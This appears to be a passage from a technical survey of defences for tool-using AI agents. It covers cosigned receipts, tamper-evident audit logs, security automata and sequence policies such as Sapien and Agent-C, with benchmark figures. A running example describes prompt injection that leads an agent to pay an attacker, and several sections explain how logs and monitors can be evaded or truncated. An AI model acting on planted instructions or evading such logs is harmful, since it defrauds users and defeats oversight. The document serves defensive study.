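Whether the two signatures come from independent parties depends on who controls the keys. Signet offers a proxy that a developer can place in front of a server without changing the server's code. The proxy makes both signatures itself, and by default it uses a temporary key for the server's side. Both signatures are valid, but the server made neither. An attacker who took over the proxy could sign for both sides. xkumakichi states the general rule that two signatures from the same process, operator or key-management system don't count as two independent observers.

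Separate keys don't prevent collusion. Suppose a contractor bills a client for every document that its agent sends to an outside translation tool. If the contractor and the tool's owner cooperate, they can cosign a thousand translations that never took place. As a partial answer, Figuera suggests checking for receipts from other services, because a real task often involves several and each would have its own. This helps only if at least one of the services is honest, and Figuera doesn't offer it as a cryptographic guarantee.

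Valid records can't prove that the collection is complete either. If an agent moves money through a tool that doesn't sign, the transfer produces no receipt.

### Two signatures on the wrong payment

In the invoice example, the agent reads the stranger's message and proposes `send_money` with the attacker's account number. With Signet, the host signs the request with the agent's key. The bank's server finds a valid signature from a trusted key on a fresh request with matching arguments, so it pays the attacker and signs the result. With agent-toolprint, the bank pays first and both sides sign afterwards. The record is valid in both cases, even though the money went to the attacker.

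The record may even weaken the company's position, because the bank can now prove that the company's own agent ordered a payment to this account. The company can no longer plausibly claim that the bank changed the account number. Whether the company must bear the loss depends on its contract and the law.

Signet would stop a different attack on the same payment, in which someone changes the account number after the host signs the request but before it reaches the server. The arguments would no longer match the signature, so the server would refuse the call. Cosigning therefore helps against tampering between the two parties but not against prompt injection, which happens before either of them signs.

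The records could still help investigators. If the mail tool also cosigns its calls and the company has kept the emails, the response hash can confirm that the agent received the stranger's message, but not that the message caused the payment.

### The party that signs last

In agent-toolprint, the tool signs last. Once the agent has sent its signature, the bank can complete the record and keep it, leaving the agent with an invalid record with only one signature. A bank that had made a mistake would have a reason to do this. The agent can withhold its own signature earlier, because it receives the response before it signs anything.

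In XAIP, the party that delegated the work signs last and can refuse to sign. Signet has the agent sign first, so the bank has a signed order before it sends any money. This shifts the risk to the company, because the bank can carry out the order and then never sign the result.

Cryptographers study this as the problem of fair exchange. An exchange of signatures is fair if both parties get each other's signatures or neither does. No fixed sequence of messages between two parties can guarantee fairness without a third party that both trust. Even and Yacobi proved an early form of this result in 1980, and Pagnia and Gärtner published a more general proof in 1999.

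At the start of the exchange, neither party can produce a complete record, and at the end both can. Each message gives new information only to its recipient, so no single message can complete the record for both parties. One party therefore has a complete record first and can then stop, leaving the other without one. Adding more rounds only changes which message completes the first record.

A contributor to the cryptography mailing list thread *Proposal of a fair contract signing protocol* notes that the problem remains even if every message arrives. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a related result: even in networks with known time limits, a fair exchange needs some process that all participants trust in advance if participants may act maliciously.

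The simplest solution is to use such a third party for every exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same moment. Each sends a digital identity card to an intermediary, which forwards the cards once it has both. A gateway that the company and the bank both trust could do the same with signatures. But this would add a step to every call, and nobody could complete a record while the gateway was down.

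Asokan, Shoup and Waidner reduce this burden with a protocol that uses the third party only if one side cheats or crashes. Either side can then force a fair and timely end to the exchange without the other's cooperation. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) considers using several third parties instead of one.

These protocols fit contracts better than tool calls. Both parties know a contract's text before they sign it, but when an agent orders a payment, only the bank knows at first whether it has sent the money. If the bank withholds its signature, an arbiter could certify that the arbiter received the agent's signed order, but it couldn't certify a result it never saw. Neither agent-toolprint's specification nor the XAIP draft includes an arbiter.

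A company can reduce the problem without one by treating a missing countersignature as an alarm and stopping its agents from using that tool. If the agents make one call at a time, the tool can then withhold only one signature before the company notices. Figuera suggests paying services only when they issue receipts. A tool that charges for each call would then lose money by refusing to sign, but this wouldn't deter a bank that could avoid a much larger claim by withholding its signature.

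### Use and testing so far

These are small projects, and most of the evidence about them comes from their makers. The Rust version of agent-toolprint lists one author, Vlad Bordei. A package statistics site shows 267 downloads of the original version. The library's 15 test cases, which the Rust version reuses, cover problems such as altered records, missing signatures and formatting differences. They show that the code follows its specification but don't test whether cosigning would resolve a real dispute.

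The XAIP draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted, and it expires on 3 January 2027. The XAIP project publishes trust scores for MCP servers, calculated from receipts. But xkumakichi reports that a single caller dominated the results in the project's public data, so such scores may largely reflect one user's experience.

Prismer-AI lists more signs of interest in Signet, including a place in Anthropic's official plugin marketplace and an example accepted into Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Neither shows how many companies use Signet, or how many of them have servers that countersign. Figuera states that no services have adopted Sello. None of these projects appears to have had an independent security test.

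### When the second signature is worth having

Cosigning is most useful when two organisations may later disagree about what one of them sent. In willamhou's example, a buyer's agent claims to have sent a purchase order with a price of 100, while the seller claims to have received 10,000. If the agent's signature covers 10,000, the error arose on the buyer's side. If it covers 100 and the seller charged 10,000, the seller has no signed order for the higher price. willamhou concludes that the signatures "tell you who's right". However, they can't show whether the agent chose 10,000 by mistake or because it followed instructions in a planted message.

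The added computing time is small and would hardly matter for a payment service. willamhou puts Signet's checks at about 50 microseconds per request. On a laptop, Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds for a service to create a Sello receipt and 0.28 milliseconds for the owner to verify one, excluding the time to send anything to a public log. Each receipt took 467 bytes.

Managing the keys and records takes more effort, because the parties must agree on whose key is whose, protect the keys and keep the original data for as long as a dispute might arise. Old records can also become hard to check. An XAIP verifier looks up the signer's current keys, so a genuine receipt may fail verification after the signer replaces a key, unless somebody has kept the old one. Someone who steals a key can put a false date on a new record, so Sello uses the time when the public log accepted the receipt,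 which the thief can't choose.

Cosigning can be worth the effort for payments, purchase orders and other calls where one disputed action is expensive. It is harder to justify when one company runs both the agent and the tool. The same administrators may then control both keys, which would give an outsider little more reason to trust two signatures than one.

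## Records of the order of calls: what they keep and what they can show

A cosigned record covers a single call. To find out how 1,200 euros reached the wrong account, an investigator needs a record of the whole run, including which emails the agent read, whether it checked the balance, and when it paid. A host or gateway can log all of this, but storing emails and account numbers creates its own risk, so some designs keep much less. The smallest useful record is the sequence shape, which lists the tools the agent called, in order, with the outcome of each call.

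A sequence-shape audit record is a log that keeps this list and makes later changes to it detectable. The name is descriptive, and no published format appears to use it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines the closest format, which is used for the Acta receipts mentioned in the last section. Each receipt gives the tool's name, the gateway's decision and the time, and must not contain raw prompts or tool arguments. Unlike a sequence shape, it does not record how the call turned out.

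### The invoice run at three levels of detail

*Auditable Agents* (2026) treats each log entry as a partial observation of what the agent did. The table shows how much of the hijacked invoice run a log keeps at three levels of detail. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Call | Full content | Hashed arguments and results | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_email`, message 1; the supplier's invoice | `read_email`, 4e1c, b07a, ok | `read_email`, ok |
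| 2 | `read_email`, message 2; the stranger's message about a new account | `read_email`, 91d3, 2f68, ok | `read_email`, ok |
| 3 | `get_balance`; 8,400 euros | `get_balance`, 70aa, c5e2, ok | `get_balance`, ok |
| 4 | `send_money`, attacker's account, 1,200 euros; paid | `send_money`, d81b, 6f09, ok | `send_money`, ok |

The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also includes the agent's plan, the capability token it used, the information-flow labels on inputs and outputs, and the version of the policy that allowed the call. With these fields, an investigator could look up which calls used a certain token after the agent changed its plan.

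*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log at the middle level. Each entry for a tool call contains the tool's name and a SHA-256 hash of the arguments. A separate entry contains a hash of the response. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so a company that wants to keep them has to store them in another system.

An auditor who looks into the payment could answer these questions from each log:

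| Question | Full content | Hashed | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent check the balance before it paid? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many payments did it make? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it pay the supplier's account? | Yes | Only by comparing hashes | No |
| Which email contained the account number it used? | Yes | Only if someone kept the emails | No |
| Did that email cause the payment? | Not for certain | No | No |

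The auditor hashes the call the agent should have made, with the supplier's account number and the right amount, in the same format. If the result differs from the logged hash, the agent sent something else. The auditor still doesn't know what it sent, and a harmless addition such as a payment reference would also change the hash.

Even the full log leaves the last question open, because the model might have made the same payment for another reason. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agents' runs, distinguishes what influenced an action from what evidence supports it. The stranger's email may well have influenced the payment, but it is not evidence that the supplier changed banks.

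### Two runs with the same shape

Now take an honest run in which message 2 is a delivery note from the supplier. The agent reads both messages, checks the balance and pays the supplier. Its shape is

`read_email` ok → `read_email` ok → `get_balance` ok → `send_money` ok

and the hijacked run has exactly the same one. Write S(X) for the shape of run X, and let T be any test that looks only at the shape. Then

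S(honest) = S(hijacked) ⟹ T(S(honest)) = T(S(hijacked))

Every such test must flag both runs or neither, however good the software that reads the log. A shape-only log is more useful when an attack changes the sequence of calls. If planted text made the agent pay twice, or open a customer database during an invoice task, the extra calls would appear in the log.

The outcome field can also mark a harmful call as a success. In IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026), for example, a call counts as a success if it met the agent's own criterion, so a payment to the attacker would count as one.

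### How a hash chain exposes changes

Someone with access to the log may want to alter it later. A hash chain makes this detectable by computing a hash for each entry from that entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose in another run the balance check failed and the agent paid anyway. An administrator who wants to hide this could change "failed" to "ok" or delete the entry. An auditor recomputes the hashes from h₀ and compares them with the stored ones. The two-character hashes below are again invented.

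| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed after the edit | Recomputed after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `read_email`, ok | 3f | 3f | 3f |
| 2. `read_email`, ok | a9 | a9 | a9 |
| 3. `get_balance`, failed | 07 | 5c, mismatch | Entry missing |
| 4. `send_money`, ok | d2 | 88, mismatch | 4b, mismatch |

Entry 4 fails the check in both cases although nobody touched it, because its hash depended on entry 3.

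Receipt formats differ in what they hash. Microsoft's *Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts*, a tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit, describes a chain in which each receipt contains a hash of the previous receipt's contents. Farley requires the hash to cover the previous receipt's signature too, because otherwise the chain would look the same if someone re-signed an old receipt with a new key.

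An administrator who can edit entry 3 of the chain in the table can probably also recompute the hashes for entries 3 and 4 and store the new ones, after which the whole log verifies. Signatures on the entries prevent this only if the administrator doesn't have the signing key. Signatures are optional in Sharif's format.

### What a valid chain can leave out

A chain can show that nobody has altered or reordered the entries an auditor holds but, as Farley points out, not that the auditor holds all of them. If someone removes the payment (entry 4), entries 1 to 3 still verify because no later entry refers to it. This deletion is the most worrying because the entry an operator would like to hide is usually the latest.

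Deleting a receipt breaks the chain only if another receipt follows it, a condition Microsoft's tutorial leaves out. The tutorial's example has three receipts, two for permitted reads and one for a refused attempt to delete a file. If someone removes the third receipt, and with it the record of the refused attempt, the other two still pass every check the tutorial lists.

Sharif's format ends each session with a closing entry, which contains a hash over the chain and should also give the number of entries. A log without a closing entry is suspicious, but an agent that crashes also leaves one out. Sharif suggests that a monitoring system should then add a closing entry marked as crash recovery. An operator could therefore cut the log off just before a payment and blame a crash.

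Some calls never reach the log. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that checks and logs tool calls by modifying the software libraries through which agents make them. The paper states that the system doesn't cover calls made outside those libraries. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how such a gap can arise. A recorder that monitored only the connections of OpenAI's agents would have logged their requests to the shared package service, but not the outside requests that the service made for them.

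Whoever holds the signing key can also write a false entry, rewrite the whole chain, or keep two versions of it to show to different auditors, and each version would verify.

### A recorder the agent can't reach

Yuan and colleagues give an example of why an agent shouldn't be able to write to its own log. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and planted text makes it send a database command that lists all users and then deletes a table called `audit_log`. If the agent's log is in that table, the attack deletes the evidence of what happened. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

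A separate gateway or process can write the log instead. Sharif recommends this once an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity, and allows agents without that assurance to record their own calls. In Hood's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge them.

This protects a company from its own agent, but it doesn't protect the bank from the company if the company also runs the recorder. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything, but this holds only if the recorder's operator is independent too. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) makes the weaker claim that an agent that records itself can produce useful data but can't, on its own, give a third party evidence that the agent's side couldn't later deny. The draft's first version,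 *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), also warns of collusion when the agent's host does the recording.

### Outside witnesses

To expose entries missing from the end of the log, the recorder has to tell an outside party how long the log is. In the invoice run, it could sign and send the statement "4 entries, last hash d2". If the company later produces three entries, the auditor can see that one is missing. Farley stresses that the statement has to be kept where the company can't change it, because anyone who can delete entries from a log can also delete a statement stored beside it.

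If the recorder sends a statement to the outside party every hour, an operator can still remove anything logged since the last one. Sending statements more often shortens that window, but it adds traffic and lets the outside party learn how busy the agent is.

A public log that only allows additions can serve as the witness. Farley mentions Rekor, part of the Linux Foundation's Sigstore project. Rekor returns proof that a receipt existed at a certain time, which makes backdating harder. Witnesses must also compare what they have received to catch a company that shows different histories to different auditors, but Farley's draft provides no method for that. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a log designed to give everyone with read access the same history.

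None of this helps with calls the recorder missed. An auditor can look for those by comparing the log with the tools' records, such as the bank's list of payments or the cosigned receipts from the last section.

### Deciding and recording in one step

If the component that permits calls also writes the log, no call can go through it unrecorded. AEGIS works this way for the calls it intercepts. The agent waits while a gateway checks the call, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and logs the decision. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the gateway blocked all 48 attacks they had selected and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. Its built-in patterns match things like malicious database commands, so a well-formed payment to an attacker would probably go through and be logged as allowed.

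Errors caused by a crash are easier to fix if the gateway logs a payment before forwarding it. If it crashes after writing the entry, the log contains a payment that may never have happened, but an auditor can use the entry to check with the bank. If the gateway forwards the payment first and crashes before logging it, the money is gone and the log has no record of it.

Sharif's current draft, unlike the first version, requires systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act to write an entry before any payment. A second entry, written afterwards, gives the result. Both entries can have the outcome "success", but in the first it means only that the agent had permission to proceed. An auditor who counted successes would therefore count every payment twice. Farley likewise warns that an "allow" receipt isn't evidence that the tool ran, and that the lack of a later receipt isn't evidence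 that it didn't.

### Where the proposals stand

The IETF has adopted none of these drafts. Sharif's, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF site lists it as an individual submission, although he is aiming for a standard. Farley's expires on 2 March 2027 and is meant only to inform.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft (updated 7 September 2026, expires 11 March 2027) describes how to combine records from several parties without fixing a single log format. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions, and each tool records what it carried out. An identifier passed along with the calls links these records. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three agents take part, one each for the user, the booking agency and the airline, and the combined records should show which of them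 is at fault.

The two are also involved in a request for an IETF session on the subject. The agenda in IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* sets aside 45 of 85 minutes to discuss a charter, so any joint standard is at an early stage.

Farley lists eleven implementations, but eight of them come from his own projects. He says Microsoft's toolkit reads receipts but doesn't sign them, whereas Microsoft's tutorial shows it doing both. Research prototypes rarely include logs that expose tampering. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found few reports of such logs, though they chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points and may have missed some.

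### What hashes and shapes give away

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a complete log may contain the user's task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it attractive to steal. Hashing the contents reduces this risk less than it seems to, because a thief can still test guesses against the hash, as with cosigned records. Sharif writes that one such hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is mathematically true but does not rule out guessing.

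Suppose a thief knows that a company pays 200 different accounts and never pays more than 5,000 euros at a time. With amounts in cents, there are 200 × 500,000 = 100 million possible payments. According to the first version of Sharif's draft, one SHA-256 hash takes about 0.01 milliseconds on ordinary hardware. At that speed, trying every payment takes about 17 minutes.

That version also contains a sample log of a 500-pound transfer, which accidentally shows the problem. The hash given for the payment's arguments starts with the same 16 characters as the SHA-256 hash of the single character "2". This input is clearly a placeholder, and anyone who tries a few short inputs will find it. The sample also gives the amount in plain text, in a separate field for the cost of the action.

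Farley's optional "commitment mode" makes guessing impractical. The gateway adds a salt, a random value of at least 16 bytes, to each field before hashing it, so a thief would have to guess the salt as well. It then combines the hashes into one value that goes into the signed receipt. The company can later show an auditor one field, its salt and a few hashes that link the field to the receipt, while keeping the other fields private. Outside this mode, an optional field in Farley's format for the hash of a tool's input may also include the first 256 characters of that input, which could expose an account number.

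Salts make investigations harder. Without them, the same email always produces the same hash, so after the theft the company could search all its logs for the hash of the stranger's message and find every other agent that had read it. With a fresh salt for each entry, it could do this only if it had kept the salts.

The sequence of calls can reveal sensitive information even without the arguments. Farley treats the tool's name and the decision as non-sensitive, but a clinic's log that shows `book_chemotherapy` reveals a good deal about the patient if anyone can tell whose run it was. His rule that session identifiers shouldn't link one session to another helps, though the time of a call may still match an entry in another record. A company could use vaguer tool names, but then auditors would learn less from the log.

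Privacy law can also require a company to delete data, and a hash chain is meant to expose deletions. Sharif replaces the deleted entry with a marker that contains the original entry's hash, so that a verifier accepts the break. The marker keeps the old signature, which no longer matches because it covered the deleted text. An administrator could therefore delete the record of an embarrassing payment and cite privacy law. An auditor would see that an entry had been removed, but would have no valid signature to show who removed it.

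### From the record to a response

Kühlewind and Birkholz call auditing "inherently post-hoc" and leave enforcement out of their draft. The company can learn from a log that the agent paid the attacker, but stopping the payment takes some other mechanism. The prospect of an audit may deter a dishonest employee, but it won't deter a model that is following planted instructions.

How much a log limits damage depends on how soon someone reads it. In Sharif's sample log, the run with the 500-pound transfer lasts 1.21 seconds from the first entry to the last. The same version of the draft gives a high-risk system up to an hour to alert its operator after detecting a broken chain. The invoice theft wouldn't trigger that alert, because its chain is intact. To discover the theft, someone would have to compare the payment with the list of approved payees or wait for the supplier to complain.

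If the company makes that comparison every night, a theft in the morning goes unnoticed all day, and the agent may send more payments to the same account. Software can make the comparison within seconds and suspend the agent, which protects later payments but not the first. To stop the first payment, a gateway has to check the call, and any record of earlier calls in the log, before it forwards the payment to the bank.

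## Rules that permit or refuse a call by what came before

A gateway that logs every call can also use the log to decide on the next one. Before it forwards a payment, it adds the proposed call to the end of the run so far and checks whether the longer sequence is still allowed. Write h for the calls the agent has already made, c for the call it proposes, and A for the set of all finished and unfinished runs that the rule allows. The gateway forwards c only if

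h · c ∈ A

where the dot means that c comes after h.

Sequence rules can limit the number and order of calls, which Niyikiza's capability tokens don't do. AGENTCAP accounts for some history by requiring certain earlier steps and forbidding certain combinations, but a sequence rule can cover the whole run.

The gateway has to identify which calls belong to the same run. The Model Context Protocol no longer has sessions, so the host must either send a run identifier with each call or apply the rule itself. The model must not control that identifier, because a hijacked agent could then switch to a new one, with an empty call history, just before a forbidden payment.

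### Security automata

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gave such rules a general form called a security automaton. It has a set of states, including at least one starting state, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and step. A monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and stops the program before it takes any step that leads to no next state.

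In Schneider's first example, a program may not send any message after it has read a file:

| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | Stop the program | Stay |

The monitor needs only the current state, so it can delete the rest of the history. A state can include a number, such as the total an agent has spent today. A gateway could use this to keep the running balance that Prakash's protocol leaves to other software. Several automata can run side by side, and the monitor stops the program if any of them rejects a step. A company can therefore write its payment and email rules separately.

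Schneider warns that a rule against sending works only if its author has identified every way to send. The attack that leaked keys from Claude Code through `ping` used one that the rule's writers had overlooked.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider proved that a monitor that watches one run and can only stop it enforces nothing beyond safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. It meets three conditions:

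- Each run either satisfies or breaks the rule, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a partial run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

"The agent never pays before it has checked the balance" is a safety property, but "the agent eventually pays every invoice it opens" is not. An unpaid invoice could always be paid later, so the monitor never reaches a step at which the rule is definitely broken. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

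Monitors can't even enforce all safety properties. A monitor can't guarantee, for example, that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it can't stop time from passing.

Gateways for agents usually refuse the call and let the agent try another one instead of ending the run. Schneider found that this variation doesn't extend the set of enforceable rules. A gateway that can also make calls itself could enforce more rules, for example by sending the supplier a payment notice that the agent had forgotten.

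### Why noninterference needs more than one run

Noninterference, the strongest guarantee that labels aim at, compares what happens under different secrets. Take the agent that reads a confidential email about a merger and may then book a room on a public calendar. Here are three agents that might do this job:

| | Deal is on | Deal is off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Books a room | Books a room |
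| Agent B | Books nothing | Books nothing |
| Agent C | Books a room | Books nothing |

Agents A and B reveal nothing about the merger because each always does the same thing. Agent C reveals whether the deal is on, but A can also produce C's first run, and B can produce C's second. A rule that checks one run at a time and permits everything A and B do must therefore permit everything C does.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a condition on a whole set of runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, whereas "no network write after a file read" is a property of single runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, extends the usual temporal logics so that a formula can refer to several runs at once. Its method checks a model of the whole system, but a gateway that monitors one live run of an agent has no second run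 to compare it with.

A sequence rule can still approximate noninterference by forbidding more than necessary. It could refuse every public booking after the agent has read the merger email, which would stop agent C but also the harmless agent A. Schneider points out that all monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce some rule stricter than noninterference. The context label in Costa and colleagues' simple planner is the state of an automaton that enforces such a rule.

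### The invoice under two rules

Suppose a company requires its agent to read the mailbox, check the balance and then pay once. With a dot for "then" and a plus sign for "one or more times", the rule is:

```
read_email+ . get_balance . send_money
```

The hijacked run makes the same sequence of calls as the legitimate one, so the gateway forwards the payment to the attacker. The rule does stop a second payment or a payment without a balance check.

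To stop the theft, the rule must also cover the data. Suppose the company adds a tool called `find_payee`, which takes a supplier's name and returns the account number from the list of approved payees. The new rule saves that result in a variable called `payee` and compares the payment with it:

```
find_payee(name="Supplier")@payee . read_email+ . get_balance
    . send_money(account=PREDICATE(is_payee))

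def is_payee(account):
    return account == payee.result
```

The hijacked run now goes as follows:

| Proposed call | Decision | What the gateway remembers |
|---|---|---|
| `find_payee`, "Supplier" | Permit | `payee` is SUPPLIER-01 |
| `read_email`, the invoice | Permit | The same |
| `read_email`, the stranger's message | Permit | The same |
| `get_balance` | Permit | The same |
| `send_money`, attacker's account | Refuse | The same |

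The agent can still pay the supplier, because the gateway would permit `send_money` with SUPPLIER-01.

The earlier result must come from a source the attacker can't write to. If the rule accepted any account number that appeared in an email the agent had read, an attacker could get their own number accepted by sending it in an email. Whoever writes the rule needs to know which tool will supply the account number but, unlike the issuer of a capability token for one payee, doesn't need to know the number in advance.

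This rule doesn't check the amount. An attacker who can't change the account could still make the company overpay its supplier, unless the rule also limits the amount or ties it to a trusted purchase order.

### Sapien: a policy written from the user's request

The notation above comes from *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy engine built mainly at Google for general-purpose agents. Sapien has a language model write a new policy for each request, because no fixed rule can tell whether a payment is what the user asked for or theft. The model is given only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an email can't influence the policy. One call to the model drafts the policy, and a second checks and corrects it.

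Besides setting order and repetition, a policy can allow a choice between calls or let two jobs overlap in any order. Ordinary Python functions check the arguments, as `is_payee` does above. For conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, a function can ask a language model a yes-or-no question. An attacker may fool that model, but the model's answer can only narrow what the rest of the policy permits.

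Sometimes the user's request doesn't contain the actual task, as in "do the tasks on my to-do list". The policy then permits the agent to fetch the list and leaves a gap for later rules. Once the list arrives, the policy model fills the gap with rules for the tasks on it. An attacker who can edit the list can get permission for new tasks, but Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has chosen to delegate to whoever writes it.

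Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton whose states mark the agent's progress. It also has to keep the saved results, because two runs in the same state may have saved different account numbers. Sapien calls each pair of a state and its saved results a configuration, and it may track several at once.

Suppose a user asks an agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to answer Bob's question. Both jobs start with a search of the mailbox. The agent's first search, for "Bob", could belong to either job, so Sapien keeps a configuration for each possibility. After a second search, for "Acme", it has two configurations, which assign the two results to the jobs in opposite ways. The agent then tries to forward a message. The check that this message is Acme's invoice succeeds in only one configuration, so Sapien permits the call and drops the other configuration. If no configuration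 permits a call, Sapien refuses it and reports which check failed to the agent.

### What Sapien's percentages measure

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. They compared it with an allowlist, a list of permitted tools that a model also writes from the request. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each policy rules out.

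| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, allowlist | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4 | 93.4 | 30.0 | 67.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | 94.8 | 22.5 | 85.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8 | 95.2 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 | 93.2 | 35.0 | 77.5 |

The AgentDojo figures cover 949 attacks per model, but the Toolathlon figures cover only 40, from 20 randomly chosen tasks. The researchers ran the full set of 212 Toolathlon attacks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In that test, the allowlist ruled out 32.4% of the attacks and Sapien ruled out 64.6%.

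For these figures, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They didn't measure how often agents fell for planted text. They counted an attack as blocked if the policy forbade a tool that the attack needed. They counted it as successful if the policy permitted AgentDojo's own attack sequence, or if a second agent, told to look for a permitted sequence that achieved the goal, found one. They decided the remaining cases by hand. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every model that checked untrusted text during the run.

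A measured attack success rate depends on the model's resistance as well as the policy, but Sapien's method gives every agent without a policy a score of 100%. The 5% to 7% that Sapien leaves open on AgentDojo therefore can't be compared directly with the 5.09% measured for AGENTCAP. Sapien's is the harsher test because its figure doesn't depend on how well an attacker words a message. It still relies on the policy model being honest, and an attack would count as blocked if neither the search nor the researchers found the route that made it possible. The researchers also wrote the attackers' goals for Toolathlon.

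Most of the attacks that remain possible depend on the meaning of text, which ordinary code can't check. They make up 82.1% of the remaining AgentDojo attacks and 84% of those on Toolathlon. In one Toolathlon case, the attacker wants a summary of interview feedback to present a rejection as a strong recommendation to hire. The agent is supposed to write that file, so the call is legitimate. One AgentDojo goal accounts for 36% of the successful attacks, and it only requires the agent to write a certain sentence in its answer, which involves no tool call.

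Other attacks succeeded because the policy was looser than it needed to be. One policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money, which would allow a variant of the invoice theft.

The comparison with the allowlist doesn't show how much the order of calls contributes, because Sapien also checks arguments, and Tiffany and colleagues didn't test a version that checked arguments but ignored history. On AgentDojo, the allowlist already rules out more than four-fifths of the attacks. Sapien's advantage is larger on Toolathlon, where the attacks use tools that the task needs.

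The agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. The main drawback is the added time. Writing the policy for an AgentDojo task took 43 to 100 seconds on average, depending on the model, while a check that uses only code takes less than a millisecond.

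### Agent-C and rules for a fixed job

A company with a customer-service agent can write its rules once. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system for such rules. `Before` requires one call to precede another, `After` requires one to follow, and `Seq` requires both to occur in order. The rules can also refer to arguments, earlier results and the current state of a database. In simplified notation, the invoice rule would be:

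```
Before(send_money(account=a), True,
       f: find_payee(name="Supplier"), output(f) == a)
```

This policy requires an earlier lookup that returned the same account number as the payment. Agent-C restricts only what its rules mention, so unlike the Sapien policy, this one permits any number of payments to the supplier and any other call. The agent has more freedom, but the company must foresee each danger. Sapien refuses anything its policy leaves out, so a gap in the policy is more likely to block useful work.

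When the model proposes a call, Agent-C turns that call, the run so far and the rules into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the run could still end without breaking a rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call without processing the whole prompt again.

The limit that Schneider described applies to `After` rules. If an agent opens a file and tries to finish without closing it, Agent-C can mark the run as ending in an error but can't guarantee that the agent will close the file.

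Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. For each setting, they added 17 tasks in which the user tries to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method. Each pair of figures below gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

| Setting and model | Ordinary runs that kept to the rules (%) | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules (%) | Forbidden goals achieved (%) |
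|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 29.4 → 0 |
| Shop, GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 3.9 → 0 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 11.8 → 0 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 2.0 → 0 |

Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its rules, so the perfect scores mostly confirm that the software works. The increase in completed tasks is more informative. A refusal with a reason seems to steer the agent back to the required procedure. The effect was larger with weaker models such as Qwen3-32B, which completed 53.3% of the shop tasks with Agent-C and 25.5% without it.

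The attackers in this test are dishonest users, and none of the attacks uses text planted in an email. Rules about identity and refunds suit that threat well, because the shop can check its own database to see whether an order belongs to the person asking. The invoice agent would need an equally reliable record of its suppliers.

### AgentLTL and the effect of a refusal

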